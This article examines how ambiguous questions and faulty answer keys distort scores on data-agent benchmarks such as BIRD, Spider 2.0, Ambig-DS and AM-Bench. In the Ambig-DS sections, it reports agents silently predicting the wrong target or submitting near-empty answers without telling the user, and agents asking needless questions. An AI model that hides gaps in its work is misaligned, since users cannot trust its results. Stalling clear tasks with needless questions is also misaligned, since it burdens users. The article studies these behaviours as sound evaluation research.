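False penalties and false credits partly cancel in the total, which makes them hard to notice. Jin and colleagues reran 16 agents after their corrections. On average, 16.4 of an agent's 100 marks went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong. The average score therefore rose by about 8 points, although about 24 marks changed and individual agents moved by up to nine places in the ranking. Not every change means the original mark was mistaken, because the corrections included rewording 19 questions, and an agent may do better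 on a clearer question.

### Agreement with an annotator

The quantity *a* measures how often the agent's reading of a question matches the one in the answer key, not how well the agent understands people. BIRD's builders prepared that key carefully, using what Jin and colleagues describe as double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but it still records only one reading of each question.

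Different groups of annotators also record different readings. Xu, Lin and Ma compared how reference queries treat ties when a question asks for an extreme value but doesn't say how to handle them. In BIRD and in the questions written for Spider, the reference returns a single row more than 90% of the time. In the questions Spider includes from older datasets about geography and restaurants, it does so in only 21 of 247 cases. An agent that always returns one row would look well aligned on BIRD and badly aligned on those older questions.

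Disagreement among people limits how high *a* can be. Suppose 60% of informed people would read a question one way and 40% another, and the benchmark uses the reading of one person chosen at random. An agent that always picks the majority reading will match the answer key 60% of the time, and if it can't ask for clarification, it cannot expect to do better unless it knows something about that annotator. On a benchmark full of such questions, system A's 0.50 would be close to the best possible result, and system B's 0.83 would be a reason to suspect that B had learned the annotators' habits.

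Some evidence suggests that systems do learn these habits. Pei and colleagues found that the gap between execution accuracy and judged intent was much smaller for fine-tuned systems than for prompted ones. They attribute this to training on BIRD's own training questions, which teaches a model the dataset's style. One fine-tuned system, CodeS-15B, even scored slightly higher on execution accuracy (50.8%) than on intent (49.0%). A developer who trains on a benchmark's conventions can raise *a* without improving the agent's understanding of its users.

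A low *a* can also come from a faulty answer key. One question in BIRD is "How many of the banned cards are white border?" The reference query returns 258 because it counts rows in a joined table where the same card appears more than once. Counting each card once gives 89, which is the answer all four models tested by Xu, Lin and Ma gave. They class this as an open choice between readings, but hardly anyone who asks how many cards there are wants repeats included. The 57% they report when either reading is accepted probably includes some questions where the reference was wrong. To measure alignment with people, a benchmark would need to record what several people took each question to mean.

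### Do users care which step failed?

One objection is that users don't care which step failed, because they want the right answer and an agent that misreads the question is as useless to them as one that gets the sum wrong. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, makes a related recommendation to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

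The objection is largely right for someone choosing between products. A company whose staff ask mostly precise questions, in something like the 70/20/10 mix, should buy system A, and it can learn that from a single end-to-end score without knowing *a* or *e*. But this works only if the test questions resemble the company's own and the gold answers reflect what its staff would mean by them, and a public leaderboard is not guaranteed to meet either condition. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage.

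The guide also says that two experts working independently on a good task would reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. An ambiguous query with one gold answer can easily fail that condition. Anthropic's example of what can go wrong is CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, on which Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%.

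The objection fails for developers, who have to decide what to work on. If system A's team eliminated every execution error, its score on the original mix would rise from 51% to 57%. If it instead got the agent to pick the gold reading of every ambiguous query, the score would rise to 74%. For system B, perfect execution would raise the score to 74%, and perfect agreement on the ambiguous queries would raise it to 57%. Both systems score 51% now, so neither team can tell from that score which problem to work on, and a team that guesses wrong could gain at most 6 points instead of 23.

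Researchers therefore read the agents' logs to find out what to repair. *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark of data agents, examined 136 failures by Grok 4.5. In 77, the answer had the wrong columns or the wrong kind of rows. In 60 of those 77, the agent already had the result it needed but added or dropped columns when writing it out. A final check against the request might catch these errors. In the other 17, the agent had misunderstood what output the user wanted, and a check based on the same misunderstanding would miss the error.

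Even someone who reads the logs carefully still has to interpret what went wrong. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) presents a set of failure types that two of its authors developed by reading 30 failed runs. Among runs that finished with a wrong answer, it attributes 57% to incorrect implementation, 31% to an incorrect plan and 11% to choosing the wrong data. Its example of an incorrect plan is an agent that averages each book's average rating within a decade instead of averaging all the individual ratings. The film example involves much the same choice, and unless the question specified which average to use, the agent's plan was a defensible reading.

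Another option is to remove one of the unknowns in advance. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared ways of asking users for clarification. To limit the effect of SQL errors on the comparison, they first gave their agent the answers to all the ambiguities that the benchmark's annotators had marked in each task, and kept only the tasks it then solved. This holds *e* close to 1, so most of the remaining failures come from how the agent handles what the user left open. However, they kept only 171 of 300 tasks in one set and 225 of 600 in the other, and their results apply only to tasks that this agent could solve when given those answers.

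## What audits of existing benchmarks have found

The comparison of systems A and B used an invented mix of queries, but several teams have examined the questions and answer keys in real benchmarks. Gomm and colleagues sorted queries from 15 datasets by how fully they specify an analysis and found that only a small fraction are unambiguous. Jin and colleagues, who checked two text-to-SQL benchmarks for mistakes, marked only about 15% of the questions as ambiguous. Much of this gap comes from the teams' different assumptions about what the system would know about the data. Jin and colleagues also found many clear questions with faulty reference queries, on which an agent can be marked wrong even if it interprets the question and computes the answer correctly.

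### Fifteen datasets judged by their wording

Gomm and colleagues sampled up to 500 queries from each dataset. (DA-Eval has only 257 and KramaBench only 104.) Two classifiers, both built on OpenAI's GPT-5, then labelled every query. One judged the data side, by imagining a researcher who has every table in the world but cannot ask the user anything. The other judged the procedure, on the assumption that someone had already found the perfect dataset. Together they produced five labels:

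| Label | A query passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | A capable system could identify what the query is about | "the company's revenue" |
| Time | It gives a period, needs none, or plausibly means the latest data | A past-tense question about a population, with no date |
| Domain | It sets a boundary, or the widest boundary makes sense | "highest-paid employees", with no company |
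| Intent | It asks for a definite operation, such as a count | "information on" |
| Method | It states the calculation, or a standard default exists | A regression with no method named |

A query counts as unambiguous only if it passes on all five:

$$\text{Unambiguous} = (\text{Entities} \wedge \text{Time} \wedge \text{Domain}) \wedge (\text{Intent} \wedge \text{Method})$$

If each of the five labels passed 80% of the time, independently of the others, only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of queries would be unambiguous under this rule. Gomm and colleagues chart the share of unambiguous queries in each dataset and describe it as "a small fraction across datasets". The share is particularly low in DA-Eval and DA-Code, which test complex analysis. Many queries state the procedure well enough but don't specify which data to use.

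To check the classifiers, an expert reviewed and corrected their labels on 148 queries from across the datasets. The expert and the model agreed on about 95% of the final verdicts. This figure is probably somewhat high, because the expert saw the model's label before deciding and may have left doubtful ones uncorrected. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) released the code, prompts and data as *Classifications of open-domain queries for tabular data analysis*.

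The classifiers' instructions are also looser than the framework in places. They allow a plain average and the latest data as defaults, so the Copenhagen question could well pass as unambiguous, even though it is the framework's example of a query with several readings.

### Data-privileged queries

Gomm and colleagues also looked for "data-privileged" queries, which only someone who had seen the data would write. Such a query may contain a column name, as in a request for the mean of "EVENTTIME", or a value that outsiders would not know, such as "order #A729-T". It may also refer to the data container itself, with a phrase like "using the provided dataset". Less obviously, someone who asks for the "event message type" has probably read a column header, since most people would ask what kind of event happened. Ordinary professional terms such as "earnings per share" do not count.

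These queries are common because annotators often write questions while looking at a table, and in some datasets programs generate the questions from the tables. Many of the 15 datasets, especially those for complex analysis, contain a large number of these queries.

When a question borrows a column name, the name identifies the table and column the user means, which the agent would have to work out from a real user's wording. In the earlier model, this raises *a*, the chance of picking the gold interpretation, even though the agent is no more skilled. An agent can therefore do well on such a benchmark and still struggle when users describe the data in their own words.

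For this task the classifier was the smaller GPT-5-mini, which labelled each query five times and kept the majority verdict. Two data-science experts independently labelled 145 queries for comparison. The table gives the percentage of queries on which they agreed:

| Type of reference | Expert 1 and expert 2 | Expert 1 and model | Expert 2 and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as a column name | 86.9% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
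| Value | 67.6% | 90.3% | 69.0% |
| Data container | 95.9% | 97.2% | 94.5% |

The experts disagreed on nearly a third of the value labels, and the model's labels mostly matched those of one expert. The labels are hard to assign partly because they include a middle category for obscure but public facts. One example is a question about the sprinter who ran 9.91 seconds at the 2009 World Championship, a time a fan might know but most people would have to read off a table.

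Like ambiguity, data privilege depends on the setting. A support clerk with a customer's email open would naturally type an order number. The label indicates a flaw only when a benchmark is meant to represent users who have no particular table in mind.

### Limits of the 15-dataset audit

Gomm and colleagues report the share of queries that are unambiguous but do not divide the rest into ambiguous cooperative and uncooperative queries. Evaluators need that division because the two types call for different responses. The five labels provide only part of it. For example, a query for "highest-paid employees" that names no company fails on domain and is uncooperative, while a system could reasonably choose a regression method for a query that fails on method. But the two types differ in whether a well-defined set of options exists, and the classifiers never had to judge that.

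The audit is also limited because it treats every query as if the system had to find the data itself. The instructions have a slot for the query but none for the table, its documentation or BIRD's written hints. Under these instructions, a phrase like "in the dataset" leaves both time and domain ambiguous because it doesn't identify the dataset. Suppose a benchmark supplies a passenger list and asks for the mean age of the passengers in the dataset. An agent with the file open has little to decide, but the query fails on time and domain. It also counts as data-privileged, so the same three words count against the benchmark twice. This probably helps explain the low shares for DA-Eval and DA-Code, where the agent receives files to work on.

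Osés Grijalba and colleagues judge ambiguity with the table available and reach nearly the opposite view of Open WikiTable, one of the 15 datasets. They write that it and another benchmark, DataBench, "mostly contain unambiguous queries", though they give no count for Open WikiTable. Gomm and colleagues acknowledge that not all 15 datasets were built for open-domain use, but they apply the open-domain standard because researchers commonly use these datasets to evaluate open-domain systems. That is a fair reason, but the shares they report do not carry over to an agent that already has the right file.

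The audit also does not score any agents, so it can show that benchmarks mix query types, but not how much the mixing lowers scores or whether it changes which agent scores highest.

### Annotation errors in BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin and colleagues kept each benchmark's own setting, with a known database and any hints supplied. They ran an AI reviewer, built on OpenAI's o3 model, which tested each reference query against the database and wrote a report. Two of the four researchers then independently checked every example it flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement. Finally, they looked for the same faults in other questions about the same databases and, for BIRD, added errors that SQL experts at Arcwise had reported in 2024.

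They found errors in 263 of the 498 distinct examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD (52.8%). Spider 2.0-Snow had 121 examples with public reference queries, and 76 of those contained errors (62.8%). The Spider figure describes the queries as they stood in August 2025, before the benchmark's team updated them that October. An example can have more than one kind of fault:

| Fault | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev (498) | Spider 2.0-Snow (121) |
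|---|---|---|---|
| Query does not match the question | The question excludes the boundary values but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| Query misuses the data | An event's budget is spread over several rows, and the query does not add them up | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong domain knowledge | A hint equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question or unclear output | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

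Ambiguity therefore affects 15.7% of the BIRD examples and 14.9% of the Spider examples. These figures include questions that are unclear only about the form of the answer. Seven of the 18 ambiguous Spider examples are the questions with the unstated requirement to remove quotation marks.

Some of the other errors would not lower a careful agent's score. For example, BIRD's hints define a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth. Jin and colleagues count this as an error because age normally means completed years, but an agent that follows the hint will still match the answer key.

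The French Grand Prix question, mentioned earlier for its eleven-minute lap, has several kinds of faults. It asks which driver in the French Grand Prix "has the slowest time in the 3rd lap". The reference query combines every French Grand Prix in the database, sorts the third-lap times as text, and returns the ID number of the driver at the top of the list.

- Sorting the times as text is a plain coding error.
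- "Who" does not settle whether to return a name or an ID.
- The race has taken place in many years, and the question does not specify whether to use one of them or all of them.

An agent could reasonably have taken the most recent race, compared the times as numbers and returned the driver's name, and still scored zero, while an agent that sorted the times as text over all years and returned the ID would have been marked correct. Jin and colleagues corrected the question to ask about "any year of the French Grand Prix throughout its history" and to request the driver's ID, and they rewrote the query to convert the times to numbers.

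### Why the ambiguity rates differ

The two teams drew on different datasets, but both included BIRD, so the difference in datasets is not the whole explanation. Xu, Lin and Ma quote one BIRD question, "Which active district has the highest average score in Reading?" Without the database, the question lacks a country, a test and a year, and it would probably fail on domain under Gomm and colleagues' instructions. BIRD pairs it with a database of California schools, which supplies most of that context.

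Even then, a district's score could mean its best school's score or the average over its schools. Whether an auditor counts this choice as an ambiguity depends on their test. Jin and colleagues call a question ambiguous if its reasonable readings return different results on the benchmark's data, or if the required output is unclear, so they do not count a choice that happens not to affect the result.

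That condition makes a large difference. Xu, Lin and Ma ran an alternative calculation on 664 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions, about 43%. It changed the answer on only 156, about 10% of the full set. Of those, they tested models on 79 where both readings are valid, about 5% of the full set. BIRD can therefore look 43%, 10% or 5% ambiguous, depending on which questions are counted. These figures cover only ambiguity about the calculation, not about which column a phrase refers to.

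The result-based test also misses choices that matter to users. For the BIRD question about male patients with Behcet disease, Klopfenstein and colleagues point out that a count of examinations suits someone studying the hospital's workload, while a count of patients suits someone asking how many people were affected. The two counts happen to be equal in BIRD's data, so the test would not detect the difference.

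Auditors also differ on when a question is ambiguous and when its reference answer is wrong. When a reference query counts repeated rows, Jin and colleagues usually record a misuse of the data, while Xu, Lin and Ma often treat the question as ambiguous between counting rows and counting distinct items. Reclassifying these cases changes the ambiguity rate even if the benchmark stays the same.

When BIRD is used as its builders intended, the result-based figures of 10% to 16% are the better guide to how often ambiguity can make a system lose a mark. If the system must find its own data to answer the same questions, the rate is probably closer to the one Gomm and colleagues found.

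### Wrong gold answers as a third cause

Of the 263 faulty BIRD examples, 185 have no recorded ambiguity. These make up 37% of the whole set. The equivalent figure for Spider 2.0-Snow is 48% (58 of 121). On many of these questions, an agent can find the only sensible reading, compute the answer correctly, and still be marked wrong because the reference is wrong.

One BIRD question asks for the total number of molecules "with double bonded oxygen". According to Xu, Lin and Ma, the reference query counts any molecule that contains an oxygen atom and a double bond, even if the oxygen is not part of that bond. Both of the AI models they used as reviewers accepted only the reading in which the oxygen is part of the double bond. This is the question's only reading, so the reference query is wrong.

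Wrong answers of this kind also interfere with the remedy suggested by the earlier model, which was to read execution skill *e* directly from the score on unambiguous queries. Let *g* be the share of those queries with a correct gold answer, and *m* the chance that the agent's result matches a wrong one. The score on unambiguous queries is then

$$S_{\text{unambiguous}} = g\,e + (1 - g)\,m$$

Suppose *e* is 0.90, *g* is 0.63 and *m* is 0.20. The score is then 0.567 + 0.074, or about 64%. A developer who mistook this score for *e* would conclude that the agent makes execution errors on more than a third of questions, when it actually makes them on one in ten. Labelling queries by type solves this problem only if someone also checks the answers.

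Other audits have also found many wrong references, though the error rates they report vary widely. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random BIRD questions by hand and collected the results of earlier audits, including NL2SQL-BUGs and SQLDriller. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes another manual correction of 412 examples, in which the largest group needed a new query but no change to the question.

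| Audit | Part of BIRD | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | Development set | 6.9% |
| *MCI-SQL* | Development set | 27% |
| Arcwise | Mini-Dev | 32.3% |
| Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, by hand | 200 random development questions | 34% |
| SQLDriller | Development set | 50.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | Mini-Dev | 52.8% |

Zhou, Colaco and colleagues attribute the spread to differences in method and in what counts as an error. The effort put into finding errors also matters. Jin and colleagues started with the 161 errors Arcwise had found in the same 498 examples and ended with 263. They may also have been stricter, as with the patients' ages, so their figure is best read as the share of examples with something wrong, not the share of marks that are wrong.

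*SALUS* attempts to automate such audits. Four language models answer each question independently, and a statistical model combines signs of error, such as all four agreeing with one another but not with the reference. On 298 examples with hand-checked labels, it reached an F1 score of 0.92 (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). It estimates error rates of 37% for the full BIRD development set and 27% for that of the original Spider. Agreement among models is weaker evidence of an error when a question is ambiguous, because all four may choose the same reading, such as counting distinct cards, while the reference follows another defensible one.

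Repairs by the benchmarks' own teams have not removed most of the errors. BIRD's team released a re-annotated development set in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors in the hand-checked sample remained. In July 2025, the Spider 2.0 team had reworded 71 of the 121 questions to make them clearer, which cannot correct a wrong reference query. Jin and colleagues found that the rewording lowered the error rate only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors in six examples.

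### Re-testing agents on corrected questions

The re-test of 16 agents described earlier gives some idea of how much these faults matter. Jin and colleagues drew its 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and had to correct 48. The agents were those on BIRD's leaderboard whose code the researchers could run. Ten used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the results are more useful for judging the benchmark than for judging current agents.

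On the original 100 questions, the agents ranked much as they did on the full development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32, and with 16 agents, unrelated rankings could easily produce a value that size (*p* = 0.23). Agents moved by up to nine places, but this overstates the differences between them, because six agents had originally scored between 58% and 60%, where one or two questions can change the order. The scores themselves often changed by a large amount, with CHESS rising from 62% to 81%.

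It would be a mistake to put these shifts down to ambiguity. The corrections changed the wording of 19 questions, the hints for 17 and the reference queries for 41, as well as some of the data. Jin and colleagues also ran a version in which people repaired only the reference queries and left the questions and hints as they were. The table gives scores for six of the agents, with ranks in brackets, and the average for all 16, calculated from the published scores:

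| Agent | Original | Only reference queries repaired | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 69% (13) | 71% (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 71% (7) | 69% (11) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 75% (3) | 68% (13) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 80% (1) | 81% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 70% (10) | 75% (5) |
| CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 58% (15) | 52% (16) |
| Average of all 16 | 62.4% | 70.4% | 70.5% |

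Correcting only the reference queries raised the average by 8 points, as much as correcting everything. It also moved Contextual-SQL from first place to thirteenth, and the rank correlation between the new and original orders was about 0.40. In this sample, errors in the reference queries could therefore account for the whole rise in the average and much of the reordering.

The wording still affected individual agents. Correcting the questions, hints and data as well as the queries reordered the agents again, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking after the query repairs alone. GSR gained nine points from the repaired queries and lost seven of them after the other corrections. The questions and hints were the likely cause, because the rankings with and without the data changes had a correlation of 0.95. But many of the hints were wrong rather than ambiguous. Isolating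 the effect of ambiguity would take an experiment that keeps the data and the correct answer fixed and varies only how much the agent is told.

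## Experiments that hold the task fixed and vary what the agent is told

Comparing an agent's scores on ambiguous and unambiguous queries can mislead, even if a developer labels every query in the benchmark and checks every gold answer, because the ambiguous queries may also be harder to compute.

For example, an agent might execute correctly on 90% of unambiguous queries but only 60% of ambiguous ones, which call for longer programs. If it picks the gold reading of 75% of the ambiguous queries, it scores 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% on them. Its two scores, 90% and 45%, are the same as system A's in the earlier example. Dividing 45% by 90% gives *a* = 0.50, so the developer would conclude that the agent misreads half the ambiguous queries when it actually misreads only a quarter.

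The remedy is to compare versions of the same task. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tests models on AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that includes ambiguous questions, unambiguous ones, and rewrites of the ambiguous ones that leave a single reading. With all three, the gap between the types splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{unamb}} - S_{\text{amb}} = (S_{\text{unamb}} - S_{\text{rewritten}}) + (S_{\text{rewritten}} - S_{\text{amb}})$$

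The first part compares different questions that are all clear, so it reflects difficulty. The second compares the same questions with and without the missing detail. The agent in the example would score 60% on the rewrites, so 30 of the 45 points come from difficulty and 15 from ambiguity.

Matched versions also reduce the effect of wrong gold answers. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) compares text-to-SQL set-ups on the same Spider 2.0 gold answers, and notes that an error shared by all of them cancels out of the differences in their scores. An error that favours one set-up's way of writing queries still biases the comparison. Shared errors also make differences look smaller. If 63% of the gold answers are right and every set-up fails the rest, a true improvement of 20 points shows up as about 13.

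### How Ambig-DS hides part of a task

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) applies the matched design to prediction tasks from data-science competitions. The agent receives a table of past cases, trains a model on it and submits predictions for new cases. To do this well, it has to know which column to predict (the target) and how the competition will score the predictions (the metric). The benchmark hides the target in 51 tasks and the metric in 61 others.

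Each task comes in three versions. The full version is the original task. The ambiguous version omits a detail and gives the agent no one to ask, though the agent can say in its answer that the task was unclear. The Ask version omits the same detail but lets the agent look at the data and then ask one question of up to 50 words before it starts modelling. A language model that knows the missing detail replies truthfully, but only to what the agent asked. The competition's original scoring program grades all three versions, and the scores are rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

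Hiding the metric takes only an edit to the instructions. One task is to detect cacti in aerial photographs, and the original metric is ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks photographs with a cactus above those without. The ambiguous version mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure for this task", so it no longer specifies whether the agent should submit probabilities or yes-or-no labels.

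Hiding the target means changing the data as well as the request. In the original bike-sharing task, the agent predicts `count`, the number of bikes rented in an hour. In the ambiguous version, the agent is asked to predict a "value". This version renames `count` to `val_1`, adds a decoy column, `val_2`, and drops the separate columns for casual and registered riders. It also replaces the names of the weather and calendar columns with codes such as `f_01`.

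Stoisser and colleagues build the decoy in three steps:

1. They take columns that have little correlation with the true target, put them on a common scale and add them up, which gives each row a score.
2. They sort the rows by this score and hand out the true target's values in order, the smallest to the row with the lowest score.
3. They add noise until a standard model can predict the decoy about as well as the true target.

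With invented figures for four hours, the first two steps look like this:

| Hour | `val_1` (real rentals) | Score from other columns | `val_2` (decoy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 10 | 1.2 | 200 |
| 08:00 | 200 | -0.4 | 40 |
| 13:00 | 80 | -1.1 | 10 |
| 20:00 | 40 | 0.3 | 80 |

Both columns contain the same four values, so an agent can't identify the decoy from its range or average. Across the benchmark, the true target is sometimes `val_1` and sometimes `val_2`. Stoisser and colleagues tried six ways of telling the target from the decoy, including asking frontier models. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 63%, and none was reliably better than chance.

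### What five models did

The table gives the results for the 51 target tasks:

| Model | Full | Ambiguous | Ask | Wrong target, ambiguous | Wrong target, ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

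Every model scored lower when the target was missing, and submitted valid predictions of the wrong thing on 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks. Few runs crashed or ran out of time. On the bike-sharing task, Gemini 3 Flash assumed that `val_1` and `val_2` were the casual and registered rider counts from the original dataset, and predicted their sum. Its code ran without errors, but its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692. When it could ask, it got the target right and scored 0.937 again.

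Inventions like this may help explain why some models did worse than chance. Choosing between the two columns at random would give the true target about half the time, but GPT-5.4 found it on 27% of the tasks.

Stoisser and colleagues checked whether each agent noticed the gap and what it told the user. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the problem in its reasoning or code in 64% of the target runs, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4 and none for GPT-5.4 Nano. Final answers almost never invited the user to correct the choice (4% for GPT-5.4, none for the others), but Gemini 3 Flash named its target in 75% of its answers. A user who reads "I predicted `val_1`" has some chance of catching the mistake, so the benchmark's term for all these cases, "unflagged", is a little strong.

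Hiding the metric lowered scores less, by 0.04 to 0.09, on tasks where the full versions scored only 0.11 to 0.31. The tasks and scales differ, so the smaller drop does not mean that a missing metric matters less than a missing target. In one task the agent had to predict which requests for a free pizza would succeed, and the original metric was again ROC-AUC. Without the metric, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted zeros and ones instead of probabilities, which loses most of the ranking. It scored 0.340, compared with 0.589 on the full version and 0.609 after asking.

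Stoisser and colleagues count two kinds of silent failure on the metric tasks. In 5% to 18% of runs, the agent built a real model for an unsuitable metric, and asking almost eliminated this. In another 8% to 49%, it submitted a nearly empty answer, such as the same prediction for every case. They attribute these to the missing metric too, but the evidence is weak. Asking left the rate of empty answers about the same for four of the five models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score recovered fully after asking even though a third of its submissions were still empty. Gemini probably submits many empty answers on the full version as well.

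### Asking too much or too little

An agent that asks on every task would pass the ambiguous half of this test and annoy everyone with a clear request. Stoisser and colleagues therefore also offered the question on fully specified tasks, under two instructions. The permissive one said that the agent may ask. The conservative one added that it should ask only if the prompt and data could not settle the matter, and that unnecessary questions would cost it. Each cell gives the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked, then the percentage of full tasks:

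| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

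Under the permissive instruction, most models asked questions almost regardless of whether they needed to. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on every full target task, and 88% of its questions were about style. The conservative instruction fixed this but also suppressed questions the agents needed to ask, especially questions about the metric, which GPT-5.4 never asked.

The paper's conclusion that agents cannot reliably tell when to ask fits three of the models better than the others. With the conservative instruction, Gemini 3 Flash was almost perfect on target tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never asked an unnecessary question on either set while still asking on 94% and 70% of the ambiguous tasks. How well an agent judges whether to ask evidently depends on the model, the wording of the instruction and the kind of gap.

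### Reading the differences for GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 on the full target tasks, 0.32 on the ambiguous versions and 0.52 after the chance to ask. Its total loss splits in two:

$$0.61 - 0.32 = (0.52 - 0.32) + (0.61 - 0.52) = 0.20 + 0.09$$

One question therefore recovered about 69% of the loss. It is tempting to call 0.20 the cost of misreading the task and 0.09 the cost of poor execution, but each difference mixes several things:

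| Difference | Value | What it measures | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − Full | 0.39 | Distance from the best known result when the task is clear | Coding errors, weak models, failed runs |
| Full − Ambiguous | 0.29 | Total effect of the edits | The missing target and the coded column names; failing to notice the gap and noticing but guessing |
| Ask − Ambiguous | 0.20 | What one truthful answer recovers | Whether the agent asks, what it asks and whether it uses the reply |
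| Full − Ask | 0.09 | The loss that remains | Questions that miss the target, the coded names, chance |

The coded names matter because knowing which column is the temperature helps in predicting bike rentals. Only the full version identifies that column, so part of the 0.29 would remain even if the agent always knew the target. A fourth version, with coded columns but a named target, would separate the effect of knowing the target from the effect of knowing what the columns mean.

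Execution errors do not explain all of the remaining 0.09 either. Even when it could ask, GPT-5.4 predicted the wrong target on 24% of the tasks. It asked on 94% under the permissive instruction, so on at least 18% it must have asked and still predicted the wrong target, because it either asked about something else or ignored the reply.

The difficulty problem returns as soon as anyone looks only at the runs that went well. On the ambiguous versions, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.85 when it hit the intended target and 0.14 when it chose another. Weighted by how often each happened, these figures reproduce its score:

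$$0.27 \times 0.85 + 0.63 \times 0.14 \approx 0.32$$

But 0.85 is far above the 0.61 that the same model averaged on the full versions, and all five models show the same pattern. Hiding information cannot have made them better at modelling, so the tasks on which they found the target must have been easier, and 0.85 is not an estimate of execution skill. Stoisser and colleagues suggest that these tasks were easier to disambiguate, which seems to conflict with their finding that nothing in the data reliably identifies the target. The two could both be true if agents recognise some well-known competition datasets, as Gemini 3 Flash did with the bikes.

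### What a hidden target cannot test

In the framework of Gomm and colleagues, these target tasks are uncooperative. No convention favours `val_1` over `val_2`, and a user who wants forecasts of rentals would not accept forecasts of a decoy. The tests therefore measure whether an agent notices that it lacks information only the user can supply. Even an agent with excellent judgement about reasonable readings would do no better than one that picked a column at random.

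The metric tasks come closer to letting the agent make a reasonable choice, since yes-or-no predictions have only a few common metrics and the agent could pick one and disclose it. But the benchmark still scores against the original metric, so the agent gets no extra credit for a sensible, well-explained choice of a different one.

Stoisser and colleagues built every ambiguous task to contain a gap that matters, and they describe the benchmark as a diagnostic test, so the 39% to 63% range also does not estimate how often agents misread real requests. Their simulated user is always available and truthful, which real colleagues may not be, but a real colleague, unlike the simulated user, could answer a second question.

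*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of missing information, in general computer tasks such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each of the 48 tasks has a full version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or absent. The benchmark scores task completion and compliance with the constraints separately. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points but compliance fell by 73.0, so a benchmark that checked only the finished product would have missed almost all of the effect.

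Nobody answered the agents' questions in those runs, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask about the goal counted as not finishing. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replace each run in which the agent asked with that agent's average result on the full version. This avoids simulating a user, but it assumes that every question recovers all the missing information. The same method would predict a recovery of roughly 0.27 for GPT-5.4 on the hidden-target tasks (94% of 0.29), but the measured recovery was 0.20. *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks, instead gives the agent a tool that uses the original instructions to answer its questions.

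### Telling the agent a company's rules

In company databases, the missing detail can also be a rule that insiders know but no column name reveals. Vendors sell "context layers" to supply such rules, in the form of documentation that an agent can look up while it works. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, tests what such a layer contributes, using DABStep, a benchmark about card payments and their fees.

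The same tasks went to agents in four set-ups. The first had only the database and its column names. The second, called "hollow", had tools for looking up definitions, but someone had emptied the definitions. The third had the company manual pasted into its instructions. The fourth, the "contract", had the lookup tools with the definitions in place. The hollow set-up is the clever part of the design, because it differs from the contract only in content. Accuracy on the hard tasks was:

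| Model | Database only | Hollow | Manual | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 13.9% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.6% | 22.6% | 42.9% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.9% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 77.4% |

Filling in the definitions added 26 to 36 points, more than the empty tools added for any model. Because Ye had to reconstruct the benchmark's secret gold answers, these figures are a few points too high. Under the benchmark's own grading, the GLM agents still scored 51.9% with the contract and 18.8% with the manual.

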